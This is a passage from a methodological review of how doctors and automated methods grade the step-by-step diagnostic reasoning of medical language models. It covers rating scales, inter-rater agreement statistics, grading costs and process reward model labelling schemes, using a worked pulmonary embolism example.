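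| Part of the note | Points | How the doctor earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0–4 | One each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One if it is vague or only implied, two if it is explicit and ranked |
| Case for the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One for a single objective finding, two for more |
| Case for the alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

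Three raters who scored the same 50 notes reached an intraclass correlation of 0.84. The original scale, which had vaguer grades, produced less agreement. *The IDEA Assessment Tool* reports correlations from 0.29 to 0.67 among 22 trained raters. Describing the grades probably helped, but the three raters were also on the panel that wrote the descriptions, so they were unusually well placed to apply them consistently.

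Much of the agreement seems to come from having raters count things. The panel saw only the assessment section of each note, so it scored whether the note displayed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. The embolism trace, for example, would earn all 4 points for a well-worded summary and 2 more for citing the surgery and the swollen calf in support of embolism, but nothing for its differential or for alternatives. Its total of 6 would still reach the threshold for high-quality reasoning, which only 53% of the real notes did. The invented calf swelling would count toward that total, and no part of the scale covers the allergy.

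Schaye and colleagues expect supervisors who use the R-IDEA scale with trainees to check accuracy as well. Researchers could easily forget that check when they apply the scale to a model. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that studies of language models have increasingly adopted R-IDEA.

Agha and colleagues designed an anchored scale specifically for AI, called REACT-AI. It covers 13 skills in four areas: gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient, and reflecting on one's own reasoning. Raters score each skill from 1 (minimal) to 3 (proficient) by matching the response to written descriptions. Each area's score is the average of its skill scores, and the total is the sum of the four averages, from 4 to 12. The scale includes several things that R-IDEA leaves out, such as recognising uncertainty and planning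 for what might go wrong. It also treats the diagnosis that a doctor must not miss separately from the most likely one.

Two examiners score every response without knowing whether it came from a model, a student or an expert, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than one point on any skill. The experts who provide answers for comparison never see the scale, because a doctor who knew that reflection earned marks would write more of it. Similarly, a model rewarded during training for naming its possible biases could learn to add a paragraph about them to every answer.

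Agha and colleagues published the protocol in September 2026 without results, which they expect in winter 2027. The panel wrote seven cases and rejected two because its members couldn't agree on the ideal answer. The first test of the scale will therefore use only cases on which experts agree, and even good results may not hold for cases on which they disagree.

Doctors can also use a scale to score each stage of a case. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into nine parts, from the first summary to a plan for what to do if treatment fails. Four nephrologists (kidney specialists) scored each part of four models' answers to nine published cases, giving 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a reasonable but suboptimal one and 2 for a correct one. The models did best at summarising the patient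 and updating the diagnosis after test results, and worst at the initial differential and choosing a treatment.

The nephrologists' intraclass correlation was only 0.36 for the average of all four raters, so agreement between any two of them was presumably lower. The difference from R-IDEA makes sense, since deciding whether a treatment plan is "suboptimal" takes much more judgement than counting the findings that support a diagnosis. The models' answers may also have been similar in quality, which lowers this kind of correlation even when raters disagree very little. Yano and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

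### Reference steps and criteria for each case

Another approach to missing steps is to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, did this for 500 difficult medical questions, a collection called MedThink-Bench. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question, and a third decided where they differed. A language model acting as judge then receives the question, the whole trace and one reference step at a time, and decides whether the trace supports that step. The score is the share of reference steps covered:

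R = |{s ∈ S : J(s, r, q) = yes}| / |S|

Here S is the set of reference steps for question q, r is the trace, and J is the judge's verdict on step s. The trace doesn't have to follow the order of the reference steps or divide its reasoning the same way.

Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with those of medical experts for 12 models and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.87. When the judge had no reference steps and had to set its own criteria, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also scored far too generously, giving the models averages of 0.82 to 0.91, whereas the experts' averages ran from 0.45 to 0.76. The method may explain some of the agreement in the first comparison, because the paper at one point describes the experts as checking for the same reference steps. Even so, the judge without reference steps correlated too weakly with the experts to be useful as a grader.

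Agha and colleagues plan to give their LLM judges no reference answer, which looks risky given these results. They think a reference would push scores upwards, but in Zhou and colleagues' study the judge without one was the one that scored too high. The REACT-AI judges will at least have detailed descriptions of each grade, and they have to match human examiners before they score at scale.

The main weakness of the coverage formula is that it doesn't penalise false statements. Suppose the reference for the embolism case had five steps: recognise surgery as a risk, list other causes, ask about the contrast reaction, choose a suitable scan, and identify the clot. The trace covers three of them and scores 0.6. Deleting the invented swollen calf would improve the trace but leave the score unchanged. Coverage complements step labels well because it detects omissions, but it can't replace them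 because it can miss invented findings.

The formula may also favour models that write more, since a longer trace has more chances to cover each step. MedGemma-27B got the highest reasoning score but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly and scored lower on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to reasoning. They may be right, but the result could also mean that traces get credit for covering steps too easily, since it would be odd if the best reasoner got most of its answers wrong. In one case, the judge gave a trace credit for an idea that the model had raised and then rejected.

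This formula counts all reference steps equally. DiagBench, from *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses weighted criteria. Senior physicians wrote about 3,300 of them for 399 cases, roughly eight per case, to specify the important steps in each work-up. For the embolism case, a physician might give five points for asking about the earlier contrast reaction and one for a tidy summary. An omission therefore loses points according to how important doctors consider the missing step.

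Qiu and colleagues used the criteria to test their diagnostic model, not to train it. On cases from outside its training source, the model earned 50.3% of the weighted score, against 39.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both scores are well below the maximum, so the criteria can still distinguish better models from worse ones. However, someone has to write new criteria for every case, and a model that takes a sensible path to the diagnosis can lose marks if the criteria were written around a different one.

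### Why graders should not see the outcome

A doctor who knows that the woman had a clot will find it hard to fault the model for considering only embolism. Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes a decision seem better or worse because of its result.

*Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses* (Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues, 1981) tested whether knowing the correct diagnosis changes the probabilities physicians say they would have given. The researchers gave 75 physicians the same case history and four possible diagnoses. One group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. The other four groups were each told that a different diagnosis had turned out to be correct, then asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing this. Physicians who were told that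 one of the least likely diagnoses was correct gave it a much higher probability than the first group had.

*Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) describes an experiment closer to what graders do. In it, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

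Both experiments concerned human doctors, but there is no obvious reason why graders would be fairer to a model. The bias would also undermine the purpose of step labels. If doctors go easy on the steps behind a correct diagnosis and are hard on those behind a wrong one, their labels amount to outcome supervision that has to be paid for at specialists' hourly rates.

A trace often reveals the final diagnosis even when it has been withheld from the grader. In the embolism trace, the scan report appears at step 5. The grader should therefore see one step at a time, with only the information available at that point, and should not be able to change a label after moving on. The drawback is that a grader who doesn't yet know about the clot may overlook an early clue that the model also missed. One solution is to reveal the outcome at the end and let the grader add comments but not change the labels.

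### A grading sheet for the embolism case

The sheet below applies these rules to the whole trace. The grader has the woman's record from the start but sees the scan report only after grading the first four steps. The grader marks each part of a step as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. An error is minor if it would not affect care, moderate if it could lead to a wrong or delayed test or treatment, and serious if it could cause lasting harm or death. The severity grade applies to all patients who would look like this one at that stage.

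| Step | Label | Error type | Severity | Carried over from | Grader's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the findings | Correct | – | – | – | Matches the record |
| 2a. Summarises the findings | Correct | – | – | – | Accurate apart from the calf |
| 2b. Adds a swollen calf | Incorrect | Invented finding | Moderate | – | Raises the Wells score from 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 3. Considers embolism and nothing else | Incorrect | Narrow differential | Moderate | – | Should include at least pneumonia and a collapsed lung |
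| 4. Orders CT angiography without mentioning the allergy | Incorrect | Skipped prerequisite, missed safety check | Serious | – | Ask what happened after the earlier contrast |
| 5. Reads the clot in the scan report | Correct | – | – | – | Matches the report |
| 6. Concludes pulmonary embolism | Correct | – | – | – | Rests on the scan, not on the calf |
| Anything else missing | None | – | – | – | Both omissions are marked at steps 3 and 4 |

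The carried-over column is empty because none of the later labels depends on the false finding of a swollen calf. The conclusion still follows from the scan without it. The differential at step 3 counts as a separate error because it would be too narrow even if the calf were swollen.

The error in step 4 is serious even though the woman's earlier reaction may have been no worse than a rash. The model had no information about how severe it was, and some patients with the same entry in their records will have had a severe reaction. Choosing the scan is not itself an error, and a grader who would have ordered a D-dimer test first can say so in the note without changing the label.

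## Choosing graders, measuring their agreement and counting the cost

Two doctors grading the same trace with this sheet will probably disagree somewhere. If developers choose or train their graders badly, mistakes will cause most of the disagreements. Good graders will still disagree sometimes, because medicine often allows more than one answer. Training still requires usable labels, and these cost money.

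### Selecting and training graders

The natural grader for the embolism case is an emergency physician, perhaps with a radiologist to judge the contrast scan. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 grades from HealthBench, an OpenAI project in which physicians judged chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. They detected no effect on disagreement when physicians graded within their own specialty. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect, and matching graders to cases still seems sensible.

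Graders' seniority may matter less than the higher cost of senior doctors suggests. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of physicians in China graded the same model answers. In one group, 80 of the 90 members were residents, who are still training in their specialty. All 45 members of the other group were attending physicians or more senior. The two groups judged similar shares of the criteria to be met, 51.0% and 54.3%, so neither was much stricter than the other, but we can't tell from this which group was right more often. A reasonable compromise is to have junior doctors grade first and senior ones settle disputes, although even senior doctors may struggle to grade a model that knows more than they do.

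Graders also need to know which guidelines to apply. The general criteria for ClinConsensus put Chinese guidelines first and East Asian ones second, and they penalize any answer that recommends a drug China's regulator has not approved. A doctor from another country could fail an answer that meets these criteria or pass one that doesn't. For MedPRMBench, doctors in China graded English-language cases, many of them based on US exam questions. The difference in country hardly matters when a grader is checking for an invented blood test, but it could matter when judging a choice of treatment. For the embolism case, the instructions should at least name the version of the Wells score and the guideline on contrast reactions to use.

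Graders' training usually starts with cases that everyone grades. For the REACT-AI scale, Agha and colleagues gave three examiners worked examples for every skill, then had them score practice cases alone and discuss the differences. The examiners could not begin the study until their intraclass correlation on the practice cases passed 0.85. During the study, the team plans to recalculate the correlation every 20 to 50 ratings and recalibrate the examiners if it drops below 0.75.

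Agha and colleagues compute agreement from the first two examiners' scores, before a third examiner settles any dispute. Computing it afterwards would make the graders look more consistent than they were. The third examiner grades the response without seeing the other two scores, and the median of the three becomes final. On this three-point scale, the third examiner steps in only when one of the first two gives a 1 and the other a 3. Correct/incorrect labels have no middle score, so every disagreement needs a decision.

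### How physicians reviewed MedPRMBench

Zheng and colleagues had far more material to review for MedPRMBench, and sent 14,982 candidate cases to 86 physicians at Grade-A tertiary hospitals, the top tier of China's hospital system. Each case contained an original trace, a corrupted copy and a machine-generated list of the wrong steps and their error types. One physician judged whether the original reasoning was sound and whether the list was accurate, and corrected either if necessary. Each result then had a second check, which a different physician carried out in 98.6% of the records.

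The checkers changed 17.1% of the records, and a later spot check of 504 records found no further errors. The first physicians also found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly correct original traces. They faulted 17.7% of the traces written by experts and 5.3% of those written by language models. This may be partly because the generated traces had already been filtered for the right answer. Doctors may also find it harder to fault fluent text, which could also affect their review of ASCENT's lightly edited drafts.

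A checker who can see the first physician's labels will catch slips, but this doesn't show how often two physicians would independently choose the same labels. To measure that, Zheng and colleagues had a second physician grade 1,000 of the cases without seeing the first one's work. These cases all used expert-written traces, and their corrupted versions contained 5,763 steps. The two physicians gave the same label to 84.7% of those steps.

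### Working out the kappa

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Two graders who tossed a coin for every step would still agree on half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is what the graders would reach if each used "incorrect" as often as they really did but scattered it at random. Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.691, and rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind it:

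pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.8471 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) ≈ 0.505

By chance alone, the physicians would have matched on about 2,911 of the 5,763 labels. They matched on about 4,882. That is 1,971 more than chance, or 69% of the possible 2,852, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

Other projects shouldn't expect the same kappa, because kappa depends on how often graders mark steps "incorrect". If both physicians used that label equally often, a chance agreement of 0.505 means they applied it to around 45% or 55% of the steps. Traces from a good model should contain far fewer errors. If graders marked only 10% of the steps "incorrect", chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 84.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.15.

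Even for MedPRMBench, 0.69 may overstate agreement. Both physicians started from the same list of suggested errors, and accepting the list counted as giving those labels, so two physicians who accepted it without much thought would have agreed perfectly. The checkers also changed only about one record in six, although independent graders differed on 15.3% of the steps, or nearly one step per trace. Unless those differences were concentrated in a few traces, the checkers probably approved many labels they would not have given themselves.

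### The vote on physicians' corrections

When a physician corrected a MedPRMBench case, the correction was kept only if at least two of three language models supported it. The models could not rewrite a label, but if they rejected a correction, Zheng and colleagues dropped the whole case without having a third physician review it. This removed 1,600 cases, 10.7% of the total.

The aim was to guard against the quirks of individual reviewers, and the models were instructed to reject corrections that were too strict or merely a matter of preference. Some of the 1,600 corrections surely fit that description. But only changes were put to a vote, so a physician could accept a faulty list without being challenged, and one who caught an error the models had missed could be outvoted.

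Suppose the list for the embolism trace included the swollen calf and the narrow differential but not the contrast scan, and a physician added the missed allergy at step 4. Two of the models might label that addition too picky, since CT angiography is the recommended test. The case would then disappear from the dataset, and no PRM trained on the dataset would learn from it.

The vote therefore disproportionately removes labels on contested cases, including those where a doctor knows something the models don't. That knowledge is the main reason to pay doctors. The remaining labels make medicine look more settled than it is. The vote could also favour the models that voted, because three of the four were later evaluated on the finished test. Any advantage was uneven, since two of these three, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first and last respectively among the nine frontier models.

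It would have been better to use the models' vote to decide which cases needed a third physician. At ten minutes each, the 1,600 cases would have taken 267 hours. OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* relies on doctors for this job, with three or more writing and adjudicating each set of criteria over three phases. Zheng and colleagues did release the physicians' original annotations along with the models' votes, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

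### Agreement in other datasets

The physicians in HealthBench and ClinConsensus graded whole answers, not individual steps, against written criteria, but their agreement is still a useful comparison. Both papers report macro-F1 instead of kappa. It is calculated by treating one physician's labels as the truth, scoring how well another's match them for "met" and "not met" separately, and averaging the two scores. Random labelling gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. When both graders use each label half the time, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one, which puts all three datasets on roughly the same scale.

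| Dataset | What the physicians graded | Reported agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPRMBench | Steps, starting from suggested labels | 84.7% of steps | 0.69 |
| ClinConsensus | Answers, against 30 criteria per case | Macro-F1 of 0.77 | 0.54 |
| HealthBench | Answers, against shared criteria | Macro-F1 of 0.67 | 0.34 |

The HealthBench figure is from *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models. It compares each physician with the others who graded the same answer. The counts in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis give almost the same kappa. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. With two graders per case, they agreed on 77.5% of cases, compared with 65% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. Raw agreement is only seven points lower than for MedPRMBench, but kappa is about half as high.

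Part of the gap must come from the material, because a planted error is easier to spot than a natural one, especially when a list points to it. In ClinConsensus, agreement also depended on which model had written the answer, ranging from 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, so explicit answers may be easier to grade. Quality doesn't explain the differences between models, because GPT-5.2 had the highest benchmark score and Grok 4.1 Fast the lowest, yet they ranked second and third for agreement.

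### Why doctors disagree

Careless or eccentric graders account for little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in grades to who the physician was and 15.8% to which criterion the physician was applying. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

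Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine itself was uncertain. A separate panel process had already tagged some of the HealthBench conversations as ambiguous or short of context. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases from those conversations, compared with 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because doctors can agree that a question is open and then agree on whether an answer makes that clear. Even so, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

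Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The embolism trace could produce several kinds of disagreement:

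- A grader who skims the record might accept the swollen calf. That is a mistake, and the grader should correct it as soon as someone points to the record.
- One grader might rate the missed allergy as moderate because they imagine a rash, while another rates it as serious because they imagine a collapse. They disagree because the record doesn't describe the earlier reaction. The grading sheet settles this by asking for the harm across all patients with the same entry.
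- One grader might want a D-dimer test before the scan and another might not. Both can defend their choice, and more discussion may not change either mind.

A practical way to tell these apart is to show each grader the other's reason and the relevant part of the record, then let both revise their labels. Disagreements that disappear were mostly mistakes or misunderstandings, and any that remain are more likely to be real. The exchange should be anonymous, because a resident may otherwise defer to a professor. Having graders repeat a few old cases after some weeks would give a separate estimate of each grader's own inconsistency.

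### Turning several labels into one

Suppose five doctors grade the decision to scan without a D-dimer test, and three of them call it correct. A majority vote records "correct", or 1. An average records 0.6. The choice matters because a PRM outputs a probability p that the step is correct, and training typically adjusts the PRM to minimise

L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where q is the recorded label. This loss is smallest when p equals q. The majority label therefore pushes the PRM towards certainty about a step that two doctors out of five rejected, while the average pushes it towards 0.6, a fair summary of their opinions.

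Averaging grades works when doctors really disagree, but not when most of them have overlooked something. If only one doctor in five notices a missed allergy, the majority still approves the step and its average score is a high 0.8. Any objection about safety should therefore go to an adjudicator instead of being put to a vote. This could give adjudicators a lot of work, because a single objection is enough to involve them.

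Both methods need more graders than most projects can afford. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties, with no majority and an average of 0.5.

The alternative is to keep every doctor's label, along with the reason for it and the guideline the doctor followed. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping all the labels when testing models, because this distinguishes a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of doctors. The same records would help with training, because an average label of 0.5 could come from two hospitals' different policies or from one careless grader, and the average alone doesn't show which. Storing the extra data costs almost nothing. It is probably best to keep everything, fix the mistakes, and train on averages only where doctors still disagree after discussion.

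### What the grading costs

Zheng and colleagues give no times or pay for the MedPRMBench review, so any budget for it is a rough estimate. If each physician spent ten minutes on a case, two passes would take

14,982 × 2 × 10 / 60 ≈ 4,994 hours

or about two and a half years of full-time work for one doctor. Ten minutes is optimistic. The two traces in a case have about 17 steps between them, which leaves roughly 34 seconds per step. Agha and colleagues allow 15 to 20 minutes to score one response on their scale, and at that pace the total would be 7,500 to 10,000 hours.

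Zheng and colleagues estimate that each of the 2,500 ClinConsensus cases took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write, depending on difficulty, and another 2 to 4 to review. That makes 34,600 to 39,600 hours in total. They put the cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan, which implies an hourly rate of 40 to 46 yuan, or around six US dollars. This seems low for hospital doctors, and the total is only an order-of-magnitude figure, so the true rate could be quite different. The table uses 43 yuan an hour and, for comparison, an assumed $150 an hour for a US specialist.

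| Plan, at ten minutes per pass | Hours | At 43 yuan an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes on all 14,982 cases | 4,994 | 215,000 yuan | $749,000 |
| The same, plus a third physician for the 1,600 dropped cases | 5,261 | 226,000 yuan | $789,000 |
| One pass on every case, with a check on a fifth of them | 2,996 | 129,000 yuan | $449,000 |
| Two passes on a third of the cases | 1,665 | 72,000 yuan | $250,000 |

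Adding a third physician for the disputed cases raises the cost by only 5%. Checking a fifth of the cases saves 40% but leaves more errors. If the 17.1% of records that the checkers changed were spread evenly, about 14% of all records would keep a mistake that a full check would have fixed. The largest ClinConsensus team took a better approach, checking 10% to 30% of each physician's work depending on its quality so far.

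Grading fewer cases saves the most time, provided they are the right ones. Zheng and colleagues started MedPRMBench from about 226,000 questions, which would have taken about 75,000 hours to grade at the same pace. They put questions to a small model, GPT-4o-mini, eight times each and kept those it got wrong at least half the time. After this filter and later automatic steps, 14,982 cases reached the physicians. But the filter checks only final answers. If the small model kept diagnosing the embolism correctly, the case would never reach a doctor, however bad the reasoning was. The OpenAI mathematics team's preference for solutions with wrong answers had the same weakness.

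It is better to choose cases by how much their labels are likely to improve the PRM. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training PRMs with and without the cases that contained a particular type of error, while keeping the training sets the same size. Including 1,416 cases with missed safety checks raised the share of those errors that the PRM caught by 20.2 percentage points, but also raised the share of sound traces with a false alarm by 1.6 points. Including 1,466 cases with contradictions between steps lowered the share of contradictions it caught by 2.6 points. Most cases contained several types of error, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of each type. Still, at twenty minutes a case, each group took nearly 500 hours of physicians' time, and the hours spent on safety errors seem to have been much more useful.

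Developers can't know in advance which traces contain a missed safety check, but they can look in likely places, such as records that mention an allergy or kidney disease alongside an order for a contrast scan. They could also train a first process reward model (PRM) on a small set of labels and send doctors the steps it scores close to 0.5, where another label should help most. Selecting steps by score would miss those that the PRM wrongly scores near 0 or 1, so developers should spend part of the budget on traces chosen at random.

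## Extending doctors' grades by machine

Doctors will never grade most of what a diagnostic model writes, however carefully developers choose which traces to send them, so machines have to label the rest. Developers can automatically grade a step by checking where it leads, having a second language model read it, or comparing it with a structured description of the case. All three methods cost far less than paying doctors, but there is little evidence that the grades match doctors'.

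### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps in mathematics without any human graders. A model takes a trace up to a given step and finishes it several times. If the finished versions often reach the right answer, the step was probably sound. Suppose the correct answer is a* and the N continuations end in the answers a₁ to a_N. The step's hard label is

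y = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, and 0 otherwise

and its soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

y = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N

Suppose a developer uses eight continuations per step on the pulmonary embolism trace. After step 1, which lists the findings accurately, six of the eight end in pulmonary embolism, so the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. After step 2, which invents a swollen calf, all eight do, because a swollen calf after surgery strongly suggests a clot. The soft label rises to 1, so the invented finding gets a better grade than the accurate list. The scan order that ignores the allergy would also get a high grade, since the allergy doesn't affect the diagnosis. I made up these counts for illustration, but they follow from the method's design. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the method removes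 the human labeller but still depends on the final answer.

Difficult cases cause the opposite error. Imagine a second patient with the same symptoms, whose scan shows a rare tumour of the lung artery that looks like a clot. The model again lists the findings accurately, but all eight continuations diagnose pulmonary embolism. Both labels are 0, although the step is correct. If the model has a probability p of solving the case from that point, all eight continuations fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 0.1 and 66% when p is 0.05. The hard label can also be too high for bad steps. If a bad step leaves the model a 20% chance of recovering, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time.

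More continuations would reduce the number of unfair zeros, but eight for each of six steps already adds up to 48 per trace. *SCAN* (2025) names noise and heavy computation as the method's two main problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared how well PRMs trained on different labels found errors in math solutions. Human labels gave the best results with the least data. Labels from an LLM judge came second, and labels from sampled continuations came last despite having the largest dataset.

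In *MedS3*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to medicine without any grading by doctors. They started with 8,000 questions from 16 datasets and had a small model explore a tree of possible next steps for each one. To value a step, the model stops reasoning and answers the question directly, up to 15 times near the start of a trace but three times from the fifth step on. The step's value is the share of these answers that are correct, later adjusted by results from further down the tree.

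Their main change was to penalise a step that lowers the model's chances. If step i has a lower value than the step before it, its label is

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, so any result above zero counts as correct. Suppose the value falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.2. The result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the middle step counts as incorrect. If the value recovers to 0.8 instead, the result is 0.2 and the step counts as correct. An ordinary hard label would accept the step in both cases.

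The change seems to help. When Jiang and colleagues used PRMs to pick the best of 32 traces on 11 tests, average accuracy was 70.0% with a PRM trained on ordinary hard labels and 73.1% with one trained on the new labels. But the penalty wouldn't affect the step about the swollen calf, because that step raises the value. Jiang and colleagues also discard every question for which the finished traces were all correct or all wrong. This avoids many unfair zeros, but it removes the hardest cases, where a doctor's label would be most useful. They acknowledge that sampled answers aren't the best way to value a step.

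### Judges with medical literature

An LLM judge reads each step, so it can in principle approve sound reasoning even when it doesn't lead to the right answer. For Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues gave such a judge medical literature to check steps against. They used 10,178 US exam-style questions and 1,500 questions from three other collections. A small Llama model wrote 16 traces per question, and the researchers kept those with three to nine steps. They also limited the number of correct traces so that the PRM would train on enough incorrect ones.

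For each question, a search program retrieved 100 documents each from clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and a collection on rare diseases. It ranked them and kept the top 32, although only about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text fitted into the PRM's input. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then received the documents, the question, the correct answer and a trace, and graded each step 1 or 0. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20, as much as eight minutes of a US specialist's time at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

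One example shows the judge's advantage over sampling. A patient has suspected Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. The first two steps of the trace correctly connect the symptoms to the thyroid. The fifth attributes the eye symptoms to overactive nerves when the real cause is an immune reaction, and the final answer is wrong. Sampling continuations gave the first two steps low scores because they had led to a wrong answer. The judge marked those two steps correct and the fifth and sixth wrong, as the experts did.

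Yun and colleagues compared the labels by training PRMs on each kind and using them to choose among 64 traces per question. Llama 3.1 8B generated the traces, and the table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single trace, with no choice | 64.8% |
| The most common answer | 70.0% |
| PRM trained on hard labels | 67.5% |
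| PRM trained on soft labels | 69.0% |
| The PRM from MedS3 | 68.8% |
| PRM trained on the judge's labels | 72.4% |

All three PRMs trained on sampled continuations did worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no PRM. The PRM trained on the judge's labels beat the most common answer by 2.4 points. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores narrowed the gap between methods, with 72.7% for the judge's labels and 71.0% for soft labels. A version without the literature also beat the PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, so part of the gain comes from the judge and the rest from the documents. With traces from Meerkat-8B, a stronger medical model, Med-PRM reached 80.4% on the four-option version of MedQA.

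Accuracy shows only that the labels help pick right answers. To find out whether they resemble experts' labels, Yun and colleagues chose three easier questions and three hard ones, which Llama answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Two senior medical students independently graded every step in five traces per question. A physician with four years' experience then reviewed all the grades and settled disagreements, producing 180 step labels.

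| Source of the labels | Correlation with experts, easier questions | Correlation with experts, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with literature | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard labels | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The (1 − p)⁸ calculation would predict the drop on hard questions, which makes the result more believable, but the test is still very small. If each half had 90 independent labels, the 95% interval on hard questions would run from about 0.59 to 0.80 for the judge and from 0.14 to 0.51 for soft labels. But steps from the same question aren't independent, and three questions are too few to represent hard cases in general.

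The judge also had the answer key and was instructed to give 0 to any explanation that didn't match the correct answer. This risks the same hindsight bias that affects human graders. For example, the judge might reject a trace from an embolism case because it ranked pneumonia first before the scan, even though that ranking was reasonable at the time.

### Rewards from a description of the case

Another approach replaces the judge's general verdict with a list of specific facts and links that the trace should contain. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) represent the reasoning for each case as a graph of medical concepts and the relationships between them. They made graphs for about 10,000 cases without having doctors grade the individual steps.

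Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote an explanation for each case, with up to four attempts to reach the right answer. Three other models turned the explanation into links such as "biopsy confirms cancer", and a link survived if at least two of them had extracted it. A program then worked backwards from the diagnosis, kept everything that led to it, and removed shortcuts that skipped an intermediate step. During training, a language model extracts a graph from each new trace in the same way, and the reward combines three scores:

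- R_node is the average similarity between each concept in the reference graph and the closest concept in the trace.
- R_struct = (reference links found in the trace) / (all reference links)
- R_chain = (reference links in the largest connected group found) / (all reference links)

Suppose the reference graph for the embolism case has five links: surgery raises clot risk, clot risk supports embolism, breathlessness supports embolism, the scan shows a blocked artery, and the blocked artery confirms embolism. A trace that includes the first, fourth and fifth links has an R_struct of 3/5, or 0.6. Its R_chain, which rewards connecting the links, is 2/5, or 0.4, because the fourth and fifth share the blocked artery but the first connects to neither.

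Like the coverage scores in MedThink-Bench, these rewards don't penalise a model for inventing a swollen calf. The allergy might not even be in the graph, because the graph is built by working backwards from the diagnosis and keeping the evidence for it, and an allergy isn't evidence of a clot.

Training with these rewards raised accuracy on open-ended case reports from 28.7% to 31.6%, and on MedQA from 72.0% to 75.4%. Rewarding the answer alone produced only marginal gains. A language model compared 1,000 of the explanations underlying the graphs with the papers the cases came from, and found 82% of the key evidence. Human experts scored 500 finished traces, and 73.6% of the automated quality scores came within half a point of theirs. This agreement supports the automated scoring of finished traces, but it is little evidence of whether individual graphs were right. Mu and colleagues warn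 that a flawed graph could reinforce wrong reasoning.

In *DiagLoop*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) invent cases instead of writing a reference for each existing one. They first encode clinical guidelines as a specification of how 49 conditions relate to 223 symptoms. A teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, then picks a condition and writes a patient who has it, along with the reasoning that leads to the diagnosis. This is much easier than diagnosing a given patient. When the teacher had to diagnose patients, its reasoning passed every check 38.2% of the time. When it knew the condition and built the case, its first drafts passed 74.9% of the time, and 90.6% passed within three rounds of revision.

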